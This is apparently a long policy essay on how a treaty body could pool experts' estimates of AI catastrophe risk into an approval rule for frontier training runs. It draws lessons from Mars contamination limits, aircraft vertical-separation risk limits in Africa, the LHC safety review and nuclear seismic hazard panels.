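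With an arithmetic mean, any one of the five assessors can block the run by answering 0.5% or more, because a fifth of 0.5% is 0.1%, which is the limit. With a geometric mean, one very low answer can get the run approved. If the other four all said 10%, a fifth answer below one in 100 billion would bring the mean under the limit, and an answer of zero would make the mean zero. One of the tournament's forecasts for extinction by 2100 was about one in 100 billion, so the body could not dismiss such an answer as an obvious trick.

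The median doesn't depend on how extreme any estimate is. It is below the limit exactly when most of the assessors' estimates are, so a rule that uses it amounts to a majority vote on whether the risk is below the limit. A state would gain nothing by appointing an extremist, but it would gain a lot by appointing one more ally. If a second assessor at one in a million replaced the one who said one in 10, the median would fall tenfold. States that chose this rule would still have to agree on who the assessors would be.

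### Whether one of the averages is correct

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, survey the main formulas for combining probability estimates and find that none works for every occasion. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that the geometric mean may be justified as a way of getting closer to the truth, but the arithmetic mean only as a procedure. Procedural fairness matters a great deal in a treaty, so states might prefer the arithmetic mean for that reason alone.

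The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the arithmetic mean can also be the right answer to the factual question. Suppose one assessor has weighed all the evidence correctly and the others add nothing, but nobody can tell which assessor it is. The chance of catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean of their estimates. In the example, there is a one-in-five chance that the assessor who said 10% is the reliable one, which alone contributes 2 percentage points of risk, however low the other estimates are.

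The essay's other main argument is that geometric averaging gives inconsistent totals. It discusses the geometric mean of odds rather than of probabilities, but the two are almost the same for small risks. Suppose one assessor gives a 1% chance of catastrophe through misuse and 0.01% through loss of control, and a second gives the reverse. If the two routes are mutually exclusive, both assessors put the total at 1.01%, so the geometric mean of their totals is also 1.01%. But if the body pools each route first, it gets 0.1% for each and a total of 0.2%. An applicant could therefore cut its estimated risk by a factor of about five by asking for the routes to be pooled separately.

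The arithmetic mean has a similar fault when the body pools estimates for the steps of a single route. If one assessor gives each of two steps a 50% chance and another gives each 10%, their overall figures are 25% and 1%, which average 13%. Averaging the estimates for each step first gives 30% per step, or 9% overall. In this case the geometric mean is 5% either way. Whichever formula states chose, they would also have to agree on the stage at which to apply it.

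Several readers who replied to the essay prefer the geometric mean of odds because it has done better in practice. One says that on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus, both it and the median consistently beat the average of the probabilities. He also simulated experts who see the same stream of evidence but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest tend to give the most extreme forecasts, so a formula that gives extreme forecasts more weight does better. That is a reasonable model of forecasters following an election, but it is less convincing for AI catastrophe, where an extremely low number may come from confidence in an argument rather than from having seen more evidence.

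Another reader imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in 10, so the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, and anyone who relied on it would waste money on tickets. A reply describes a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of being infected within a year by a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimates on the sequence's length, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes covid. No formula can tell these cases apart, because the estimates are the same in both, so the body would have to ask the tenth assessor for reasons.

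The right probability can lie outside the range of the estimates. Suppose two inspectors both start at 1%, then each finds a different and unrelated fault in a developer's safeguards and raises her estimate to 10%. Any average of their estimates is 10%. But each fault raised the odds of catastrophe from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11, so both together raise them by a factor of 121, which gives a probability of 55%. If both inspectors had found the same fault, 10% would be right. A body therefore needs to know how much the assessors' evidence overlaps before it can combine their estimates properly, and a formula written into a treaty years earlier can't supply that information.

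### Weighting experts by test questions

All of these averages count each assessor equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser asks about quantities in the experts' own field. The experts don't know the true values, but the organiser will find them out. For each quantity, an expert gives a range, typically with a 5% chance that the true value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above.

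The method scores experts on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy measures how well an expert's ranges match the true values. The score is roughly the probability that someone whose 90% ranges really were 90% reliable would do at least as badly. That probability is about one in 110,000 if seven of ten true values fall outside the ranges, and 65% if only one does. Information rewards narrow ranges, since anybody can be accurate by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts below a minimum accuracy get no weight.

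In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. The best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) add that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate, which is a good reason not to trust experts without testing them.

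When Colson and Cooke scored weighting on the same questions that had set the weights, it beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. That was an easy test, so they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest. Weighting then won in 26 of the 33 studies, and they put the chance of a result that good at 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. The weighted ranges were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their accuracy score was about three-quarters as high. An approval body might not accept lower accuracy in return for a narrower range, because it cares more about whether the true risk lies above the top of the range.

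Earlier researchers had found weaker results for weighting by removing one question at a time and predicting it from the others. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against weighting. If one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the tosses come out evenly, the experts deserve equal weight and their average is correctly 50%. But removing one tail from the record gives the first expert four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse.

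The dispute continued in *Risk Analysis*, where Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts was worthwhile. A reply in the same issue, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts had performed. The method seems to beat equal weights more often than not, though by less than its results on the original questions suggest. In one of the 33 studies, equal weights did better however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

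For AI, the method would work best on quantities such as the number of ransomware gangs, because organisers can find similar questions with known answers. It would help much less with the probability of extinction. Forecasters' accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk, so weighting by accuracy would probably not narrow the range of estimates.

States would also have to accept that the method may give some experts no weight. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the weighting scored exactly the same as the best single expert, which suggests that this expert got all the weight. If that happened on an international panel, one American might decide whether a Chinese company could train its model, or the reverse. Governments would therefore argue about the test questions, since American experts would presumably do better on questions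 about American companies, but they would at least have that argument before anyone knew the answers.

### Rules that look at the highest estimates

A body that is more worried about approving a dangerous run than about refusing a safe one could use the upper end of the range instead of the average. It might refuse any run unless at least 80% of assessors put the risk below the limit. In the five-person example, the run fails because the second-highest estimate is 1%. Under this percentile rule, one very high estimate can't block a run, as it could with the arithmetic mean, and one very low estimate can't get a run approved. But a government could still pack the panel. If it added 15 assessors who said one in a million, 80% of the new panel of 20 would be at or below one in a million, and the run would pass. States would have to agree on the percentage and on the size and membership of the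 panel.

The strictest version gives every assessor a veto, which would appeal to countries with no frontier developer. But a larger panel would be more likely to block a safe run by mistake. Suppose a run is safe, and each of ten honest assessors has a 10% chance of mistakenly putting the risk above the limit. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks the run. With 20 assessors, the chance is 88%. A government could also use its veto as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. States could require a written reason for each veto, but then someone would need the power to reject a bad reason.

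Another approach is to represent disagreement as a range. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that if one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 40%, the group's opinion could be the whole interval from 20% to 40%. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a way to decide with such a set of probabilities. The decision-maker works out each option's expected result under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best.

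Suppose a run would bring a benefit of 1 if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, and credible estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from one in a million to 10%. The expected result of approval is about 1 at the lowest estimate and about −99 at the highest. If refusal leaves the world as it is, its result is 0, which is better than −99, so the body refuses.

But the rule applies to refusal too. A government that shared Amodei's fear of going too slowly might claim that refusal carries a risk of up to 20%, because a less careful developer would train the model instead. The worst result of refusing would then be −200, and the rule would lead to approval. Each side would have a reason to emphasize the worst credible consequence of the other's preferred choice.

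States would therefore have to agree on which probabilities count as credible. If the body accepted any figure a qualified researcher would defend, MIRI's near-certainty of catastrophe would set the worst case for every attempt at superintelligence. If it accepted only figures backed by evidence from past cases, it might have no figures to use.

States would also have to negotiate the rule and the limit together, because a state that gave way on the pooling rule could recover what it had lost by demanding a different limit. The five-person panel's estimates would fail a limit of 0.1% under the arithmetic mean but pass a limit of 3%. Under a worst-case rule, they would pass only if the limit were above 10%. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harm that is severe and irreversible, and some regulators build one into the limit itself. Under the Dutch nuclear limit,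 an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Combining such a limit with a worst-case estimate would count the same caution twice.

### Comparing a run with one already approved

Assessors who can't agree on the probability of catastrophe may still agree on how much riskier one training run is than another. All five in the example could accept that a new run is about twice as dangerous as last year's, although their estimates for either run differ by a factor of 100,000. The body could set last year's run as the standard and approve anything no more dangerous. A mistake that raised or lowered an assessor's estimates for both runs by the same factor would not affect the comparison.

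Under this rule, states would have to grant the first approval without a number for the risk. They might agree to accept models that are already in wide use, if only because nobody expects to withdraw them. A strict version of the rule would block most frontier runs unless safeguards improved as fast as capabilities. A looser version might allow each run to be 10% riskier than the last. After 50 such increases, or two and a half years at 20 runs a year, the latest run would be 117 times as risky as the first.

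Drafters could stop the drift by comparing every run with the same fixed model. The comparison would get harder as new models became less like the fixed one, and after a few years assessors would probably disagree about the ratio as much as they now do about the probability. States would also have to decide whose model to use as the standard.

### Assessors who want a particular verdict

So far the honest assessors have reported what they believe, but a fixed limit gives anyone who wants a run approved a reason to report a low number. Koessler and colleagues point out that the estimate involves so much judgment that a company can get the figure it wants and still make it look plausible.

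Even assessors who care only about safety may not report honestly if the rule uses the arithmetic mean. Suppose four assessors say 0.01% and a fifth sincerely believes 0.3%. The average is 0.068%, which is below a limit of 0.1%, so the body allows the run, although she thinks it should refuse. If she reports 0.5% instead, the average rises to 0.108% and the body refuses. Her colleagues can expect this and lower their own figures. Under the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median exceeds the limit only if at least three of the five estimates do, and hers already does. This is probably the best argument for the median, though the median doesn't stop a government from appointing people who will say what it wants.

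Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates and require more assessors, from more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. They also suggest splitting the risk into steps and giving each to a different person. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps with planning, another with acquiring the material, and others with growing, preparing and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step finds it harder to aim for a particular total. If a company's allies filled all five positions and each halved the true figure, the total would be 32 times too low, but a single ally who did the same could only halve it. One ally could still make the total far too low by putting a step at one in a million, so the body would need several people on each step and should probably take their median.

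A body could also use the estimates only to set capability thresholds, so that it collects them before anyone knows whom they will affect. Koessler and colleagues expect this to make an estimate's effect on the final decision less obvious, though still visible. But most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, so the US government could guess whose companies would reach the thresholds first.

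## When states adopted such a number before

International bodies have at least twice set a probability limit on an event too rare to measure by counting. One limit covered microbes carried to Mars, and the other covers collisions between aircraft flying one above the other. The bodies dropped most of the Mars limit after 20 years but still use the aircraft limit. European governments set no limit when they jointly built and ran a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth.

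### A risk budget for Mars

A spacecraft that carries bacteria to Mars could ruin the search for life there, because a later mission might mistake their descendants for native Martian life. In 1964 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, accepted two limits to prevent this. According to the US National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, the chance that a lander carried even one living organism had to be below one in 10,000, and the chance that an unsterilised orbiter or passing probe would accidentally hit Mars could be no more than three in 100,000.

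In 1969 COSPAR added a limit of one in 1,000 on the overall chance that anyone would contaminate Mars during the "period of biological exploration", which it expected to end in 1988. Each spacefaring nation received a share of this risk. According to the space lawyer Tennen, in *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, each nation then divided its share among its own missions. An AI treaty that capped the total risk from all training runs could divide the risk in the same way.

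To divide a total allowed risk among missions, planners need to know how many missions there will be. In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and a colleague, Sidney Coleman, assumed 60 landers and 30 orbiters or passing probes. With equal shares, each of the 90 missions could run a risk of about one in 90,000. By 1988 only a handful of spacecraft had reached the surface, so the planners could have allowed each one a much higher risk. An AI body might instead underestimate how many models developers would train and use up its total allowed risk early.

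To show that a mission met its limit, an agency multiplied six factors:

P(contamination) = N × R × P(survival) × P(impact) × P(release) × P(growth)

| Factor | Meaning | Main source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation | Laboratory counts |
| R | Fraction left after sterilisation | Tests of the sterilising method |
| P(survival) | Chance that a microbe survives the journey | Models and simulated space conditions |
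| P(impact) | Chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface | Trajectories and crash records |
| P(release) | Chance that the microbe gets out of the spacecraft | Engineering models |
| P(growth) | Chance that it then multiplies on Mars | Judgment |

Even the laboratory counts were rough. Technicians heat a sample to 80°C and count the colonies that grow within three days, but laboratory culture can miss as many as 99% of microbes, so a count could be a hundred times too low. The uncertainty about growth was far larger. The National Research Council's *History of Recommended Values for Probability of Growth* (2006) shows that estimates of this probability varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

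A sample calculation in the National Academies' 1992 *Assessment of the 1978 Report* shows how much the number of microbes allowed on a spacecraft depends on the estimated chance that they could grow on Mars. A 1978 committee had put that chance at less than one in ten billion near the surface, away from the poles. If a microbe also has one chance in 100 of surviving the journey and one in 100 of getting out of the spacecraft, its chance of contaminating Mars is at most one in 100 trillion. A limit of one in 1,000 on the total chance of contamination then allows 100 billion microbes, or 100,000 per square centimetre on a spacecraft with 100 square metres of surface. If the chance of growth were ten billion times higher, the same limit would allow ten microbes in total.

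Some of the variation came from new evidence rather than disagreement. Estimates fell as probes found Mars to be cold, dry and chemically hostile, and the two American Viking landers sent back the first detailed measurements from the surface in 1976. But the 1978 committee still had to choose its values subjectively, and other scientists disputed them. The 1992 reviewers thought that further attempts to estimate the probability of growth would be "purely subjective" without crucial data that nobody had, and they recommended abandoning the calculation.

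### Categories in place of the formula

By then COSPAR had stopped relying on it. NASA had looked for a simpler system after the 1978 report, and COSPAR adopted NASA's proposal in 1984. The new policy sorted missions into five categories by destination and by what they would do there. Missions to places of no interest for the origin of life needed no precautions, and those with a remote chance of spoiling later research needed only paperwork. Orbiters and landers bound for places like Mars had to meet stricter rules, and missions returning to Earth had their own category.

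Later revisions made the rules for Mars more specific. A lander without instruments for detecting life may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, roughly what the Viking landers carried before heat sterilisation, while the limit for a lander that looks for life is 30. Engineers can check whether a lander meets either limit without judging whether bacteria would grow on Mars.

This is the same move from risk to capability that Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI, and it leaves a probability hidden in the rule. The National Academies point out that anyone who chooses a level of cleanliness and also wants the chance of contamination below some number has assumed something about growth. With the survival and release figures from the sample calculation, 300,000 spores keep the risk below one in 1,000 only if the chance of growth is below about one in 30,000. (This counts only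 spores, and other microbes would make the assumption more demanding.)

By 1984 that assumption was easy to accept. The highest of the 1978 committee's values, one in ten million for the polar ice caps, was about 300 times below the limit. Scientists could still disagree about growth by a factor of 1,000 without affecting the rule, because all their estimates were below the limit. The change to categories therefore probably worked partly because the Viking results had moved the estimates well away from the limit. No comparable results have moved estimates of AI capabilities well away from their thresholds.

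COSPAR's policy still includes some probabilities (COSPAR, 2021). It keeps one in 1,000 as a guideline for cases where somebody needs a number and no other rule supplies one. It also limits the chance that any part of the launch rocket hits Mars within 50 years to one in 10,000. An orbiter may have up to a 1% chance of hitting the planet in its first 20 years and up to 5% in the following 30, but is exempt if it is clean enough that a crash would not matter. These limits have survived because engineers can calculate the chances from fairly good data on orbits and past failures.

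Some icy bodies, including Pluto and Saturn's moon Titan, are an exception. A mission to one of them qualifies for the lighter rules only if it has less than one chance in 10,000 of putting a living organism into liquid water under the surface. The analysis must consider whether the water exists and whether anything could reach it, but nobody has drilled there to find out. So scientists still sometimes accept a strict limit on a probability they have to guess.

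None of these numbers ever had the force of law. Tennen describes the original limits as scientific self-regulation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which does bind states, requires them to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds but gives no probability. COSPAR could therefore replace the numbers without asking governments to negotiate a new treaty, but governments could also ignore them at little legal risk. The same would be true of an AI treaty that left its number to a scientific committee.

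### Five fatal accidents per billion flight hours

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, coordinates the aircraft limit. High-flying jets used to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically. From the 1990s, one region after another halved the gap to 1,000 feet for heights between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. The change adds six flight levels and lets more aircraft use the heights where they burn least fuel, but it leaves less room for error.

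States accept reduced vertical separation between aircraft on condition that the loss of that separation causes no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. A separate limit of 2.5 per billion applies to the risk from the aircraft's own equipment. In *Aircraft ASE and RVSM Collision Risk Analyses*, a presentation for the US aviation regulator, Falk (2017) calculates that the overall limit allows about one fatal accident every 20 years over the continental United States.

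By the rule of three, showing that the risk of collision is below the limit would take 600 million flight hours without a collision. Airlines in the African region fly about 550,000 hours a year at these heights, so the region would need more than 1,000 years. Instead of counting collisions, monitoring agencies measure the errors that could lead to one and calculate how often collisions would result.

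Monitoring systems first record how far each type of aircraft flies from the height its instruments show. On the ocean routes controlled from Anchorage, for example, Boeing 747-400s were off by about 85 feet on average and 777-200s by about 15. Radar shows how far aircraft stray from the height controllers assigned. An agency uses these errors to calculate the chance that two aircraft meant to be 1,000 feet apart are at the same height. Falk puts this chance at 4.7 in a billion for the Pacific.

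The agency then works out how often aircraft pass close enough for this to matter. *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024), by Australia's monitoring agency, AAMA, explains that the model treats aircraft as boxes that collide when they overlap in length, width and height at once. If two aircraft take a minute to pass each other and do so six times an hour, they overlap lengthways a tenth of the time. The agency estimates the sideways overlap in a similar way, from how closely aircraft follow the same route. Better navigation increases this overlap, because satellite guidance puts aircraft more exactly on the same line.

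Most of the risk often comes from human mistakes. A pilot may climb without permission, or a controller may give the next control centre the wrong height. Crews and controllers report these deviations, and the agency adds up the minutes aircraft spent at a wrong level and the number of levels they crossed. In 2023 the Australian agency received 65 reports covering about 48 minutes, out of some 1.2 million flight hours. It estimated the total risk at 1.51 per billion. Almost half of the risk from mistakes came from one 13-minute error, in which controllers handed over an aircraft as flying at 31,000 feet when it was at 33,000.

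Thirteen regional agencies do this work, and according to Falk they all use the same method. One is Chinese and another covers North America, so China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most for AI, already calculate one kind of catastrophic risk the same way.

### What happened in Africa

Africa planned to halve the vertical gap between aircraft from September 2006, and its monitoring agency commissioned a risk estimate from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. In *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean*, Moek and Smeltink (2005) found that the equipment easily met its limit, but they put the total risk at 65.2 per billion, 13 times the limit for total risk.

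Three incidents in which aircraft settled at a wrong level, out of 240,708 flight hours, accounted for 26 of the 65. Moek and Smeltink calculated from these incidents that an aircraft would be at the same height as traffic on a neighbouring level with probability 3.12 × 10⁻⁷. They multiplied this by the chance that the two aircraft overlapped sideways (0.106), the number of aircraft passed per hour (0.384) and a correction for speed and shape (1.027). They then doubled the result because a collision destroys two aircraft:

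2 × (3.12 × 10⁻⁷) × 0.106 × 0.384 × 1.027 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁸

That is 26 per billion, five times the whole limit. A different model of how deviations lead to collisions gave a total of about 343 per billion from the same data, or some 70 times the limit. So even with agreed data and well-understood physics, the choice of model changed the answer by a factor of five. The verdict was the same because both results were far above the limit.

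African states postponed the change and tried to reduce the number of incidents. Two years later, in *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean*, Moek and Smeltink (2007) estimated 15.4 per billion, three times the limit. The estimate fell partly because of a lower estimate of how often aircraft passed each other, which they could not explain, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with safer flying. They also warned that the result depended heavily on flight hours reported for Cape Town and Johannesburg, which they could not verify. Leaving out the data from those two regions would have raised the estimate to about 43 per billion. They recommended at least one more assessment before the change.

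In February 2008 the programme published its safety case, Lapie, Beaulieu and colleagues (2008), in *AFI RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case Core Document*. It called the change "tolerably safe", subject to conditions, while a third risk estimate was still on its way. It set the start for 25 September 2008. The new separation went into use, and estimates published by ICAO show what followed:

| Period | Fatal accidents per billion flight hours | Multiple of the limit |
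|---|---|---|
| 2005 assessment | 65.2 | 13 |
| 2007 assessment | 15.4 | 3 |
| 2008–09, start of operations | 31.2 | 6 |
| 2012, lowest estimate up to 2019 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 2015, highest estimate up to 2019 | 141.2 | 28 |
| 2018 | 75.4 | 15 |

Every estimate from the start of operations to 2019 was above the limit, and ARMA, the African monitoring agency, reported that the region exceeded it again in 2020. After reviewing the 2024 data, the agency still hoped to get closer to the limit, but aircraft have kept flying 1,000 feet apart.

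Flying over Africa was not necessarily as dangerous as these numbers suggest. The 2005 and 2007 calculations deliberately left out the safety benefit of the device that warns pilots of a collision and tells them to climb or descend. Missing reports, though, probably made the estimates too low. Even in 2020, when the agency received more data than in any earlier year of operation, it had only about two-thirds of the monthly reports it wanted. Moek and Smeltink noted in 2005 that better reporting would at first raise the estimated risk. A country that reports its mistakes honestly therefore makes its region look more dangerous than one that sends no reports.

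The limit still helped to delay the change by two years and gave engineers a reason to look for the causes of incidents. But when the estimate stayed above the limit, the states treated it as a target to work towards. An agency that finds the limit exceeded proposes remedial actions. In Africa, exceeding the limit did not lead to a return to the old separation.

Richer regions exceed the limit too. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) puts the vertical collision risk for 2025 at 5.67 per billion in the Pacific, slightly above the limit, and 1.55 in Asia. Japan's agency estimated 4.91 per billion for its airspace in 2024, so one more long deviation could have pushed it over the limit.

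The same report shows that the number was useful even though it didn't stop any flights. Agencies map where deviations happen and look for fixes. At the boundary between the Mumbai and Muscat airspaces, reported deviations fell from 138 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, and the estimated risk from mistakes fell from 2.79 to 0.04 per billion. India had started tracking aircraft there by satellite. AI companies could presumably use incident reports similarly to find weak safeguards, even if nobody could turn the reports into a probability of catastrophe.

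### The collider that went ahead without a number

In 2008, CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belonged to 20 member states. That September it was due to start the Large Hadron Collider, which would collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared a collision would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

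Five physicists examined these fears for CERN in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Their main argument was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already produce the same kinds of collision when they hit the atmosphere. They estimated that cosmic rays had carried out the equivalent of the collider's whole research programme on Earth at least 100,000 times. They didn't estimate a probability of disaster or set an acceptable one.

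The cosmic-ray argument has a gap for black holes. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so some of its products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addresses this gap using white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous to the Earth, they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be very old. Standard theory also predicts that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost instantly, but the white dwarf argument works even if that theory is wrong.

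Similar fears had arisen in 1999 about an American collider at Brookhaven, and one group of physicists used astronomical evidence to put the chance of disaster below one in 50 million. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that with six billion people alive, this bound still allowed an expected toll of 120 deaths. He thought a limit consistent with ordinary radiation policy might be one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per year, which is ten million times stricter than the looser end of Russell's limit for AI. Most physicists thought the true risk was far below the published bound, but publishing it had led to an argument about what risk was acceptable.

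CERN's approach did not persuade Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory, who maintained that tiny black holes would not evaporate and might consume the Earth within years. Rainer Plaga, a German physicist, described a kind of black hole that he thought the review had not ruled out, and Giddings and Mangano replied that his scenario was inconsistent. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, so critics could fairly complain that the laboratory was judging itself, but a committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed the review. The reviewers and the committee could still have missed the same mistake in the argument, and the formula of Ord and colleagues would count that chance.

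Opponents also went to court, without success. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt while it considered a complaint from Rössler and others. Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a science writer, sued in Hawaii because the US government had helped pay for the collider. A judge dismissed their case in September 2008, ruling that the court lacked jurisdiction because the US had contributed too little and had too little control. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

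In 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint, from a woman who wanted the government to use its influence at CERN to stop the experiments. The court held that she had to give a coherent account of how the collider could cause the damage she feared, however great that damage might be. That puts the burden of proof on the person who fears a catastrophe, the reverse of what Russell proposes. If courts took the same view of AI, a citizen could probably not stop a training run by saying that its safety was unproven. A treaty would have to explicitly give an approval body the power to stop a run on those grounds.

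### Measurement, stakes and shared interest

The most obvious explanation for the different outcomes is whether the inputs could be measured, and it accounts for much of the difference. COSPAR stopped using its formula because nobody could estimate growth on Mars, but it kept limits on crashes, which engineers can predict. Aviation has kept its limit for decades because agencies can measure height errors. CERN could cite billions of years of natural collisions. The main evidence against this explanation is the limit for icy moons, which has survived even though its inputs are largely guesses.

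But good measurement doesn't make states obey a limit. In the African case, everyone involved could see that the estimate was too high, and the change still went ahead. Measurement is therefore useful mainly for keeping a number credible after states have decided they want one.

In aviation, the agency can calculate the chance that an aircraft at the wrong height will hit another, because it knows how many aircraft are nearby and how big they are. The chance that an escaped AI model would kill millions of people is more like the chance that microbes from Earth would grow on Mars, as estimated before Viking. Nor can states use the argument that colliders are safe because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions, since frontier models have no natural equivalent.

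States seem to have been willing to accept a numerical limit for Mars because it didn't threaten to keep either superpower off the planet. The limit determined how clean a spacecraft had to be, and if a mission looked too risky, engineers could sterilise the spacecraft. Viking's heat treatment reduced the number of spores by a factor of 10,000, whatever anyone believed about the chance of microbes growing on Mars. An AI developer has no method that reliably cuts the risk of losing control by a known factor, so a strict limit might stop its project entirely.

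In aviation, postponing the new separation cost African states some fuel and airspace capacity. Even that was apparently enough to make them proceed above the limit. A two-year delay in frontier AI could cost a company its lead and a government what it sees as a military advantage. If states would not wait for a few more flight levels, it is hard to believe that they would wait for an AI estimate to fall below one in a million. (Supporters of a limit could reply that African governments expected few deaths either way, and would have been more careful with a technology that might kill everyone.)

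Shared interest offers the most hope for AI, because the Mars limit emerged during the space race. In March 1962, months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy about experiments that might hinder other countries' exploration of space. He suggested that states should discuss and agree on them first. A Soviet draft from the same year would in effect have given each state a veto over such experiments. The final declaration in 1963 required only consultation, but two hostile governments had recognised that either could spoil Mars for both. States have a similar shared interest in aviation, because an aircraft at the wrong height endangers anyone nearby, whatever their nationality.

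Avoiding extinction would be an even stronger shared interest if governments agreed that extinction was a serious possibility. In the Mars and aviation cases, they could agree on the interest before they agreed on the number. They didn't need to know the exact chance of contamination to see that it would be bad for their own scientists, and precautions were cheap enough to be worth taking against a small risk. The precautions that would matter most for AI would require governments to give up much more. A government that puts the risk from a training run at one in ten may want a rival to stop, and may even be willing to stop itself, but one that puts it at one in a billion will think it is giving up a great deal for almost nothing. So whether states share enough of an interest to accept a limit on AI depends partly on the probability they can't agree on.

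## Who could settle rival estimates

In 1989 American officials had two rival estimates of how likely earthquakes were to shake the country's nuclear plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made one for the US nuclear regulator, covering 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, made the other, covering most of the same sites. Large earthquakes are so rare in that region that scientists did not understand their causes well, so both teams relied heavily on expert judgment.

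For each site, the teams estimated the chance that shaking would exceed various strengths in a given period. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that the teams' mean estimates differed significantly for most sites, while their medians were much closer. The difference was important for policy, and several studies tried to explain it without complete success.

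One expert can cause a difference like this. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at a plant at one in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at one in 100 (invented numbers). Their median is one in 100,000, but their mean is about one in 500. A second team that happened not to invite the fifth expert would get the same median and a mean 200 times lower.

In 1993 the regulator, the US Department of Energy and EPRI jointly set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members wrote the 1997 report. Some of those involved wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it declined to say which was correct. After reviewing many earlier studies, it concluded that rival results usually came from differences in procedure rather than in earth science. Livermore, for instance, had questioned its experts individually, while EPRI had put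 geoscientists into teams and had its own analysts model how shaking spreads. The committee therefore wrote a procedure for future studies.

### Representing disagreement

The procedure has four levels. In the simplest, one person or a small team, called the integrator, reviews the literature and estimates the hazard. Higher levels involve more experts and more discussion, and at Level 4 the integrator runs a formal panel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in its updated 2018 guide that higher-level studies are more likely to capture the full range of defensible views. It expects anyone replacing a study for a critical nuclear facility to use Level 3 or 4.

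In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues summarize the faults they had found in earlier studies. Nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result, experts had too little face-to-face discussion, and sponsors sometimes fixed in advance a rigid formula for combining the answers. Experts were also unsure whether to defend their own theories or judge everyone's.

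The committee separated proponents, who argue for one model, from evaluators, who weigh all the models and give their own probabilities, and integrators, who estimate how the whole community of informed specialists would divide. At Level 4, proponents can come to argue their case, but panel members serve as evaluators and then as integrators. During discussions, listeners must be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it, whether or not they accept it.

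This kind of facilitation also catches misunderstandings about the question. Budnitz and colleagues describe a study of the Peach Bottom reactor in which experts gave probabilities for the pressure at which the containment building would fail. The reviewers interpreted the question differently, and the experts debated whether there was one true pressure unknown to them or whether the pressure would vary by chance. AI experts could easily confuse chance and ignorance in the same way when they give a 10% risk.

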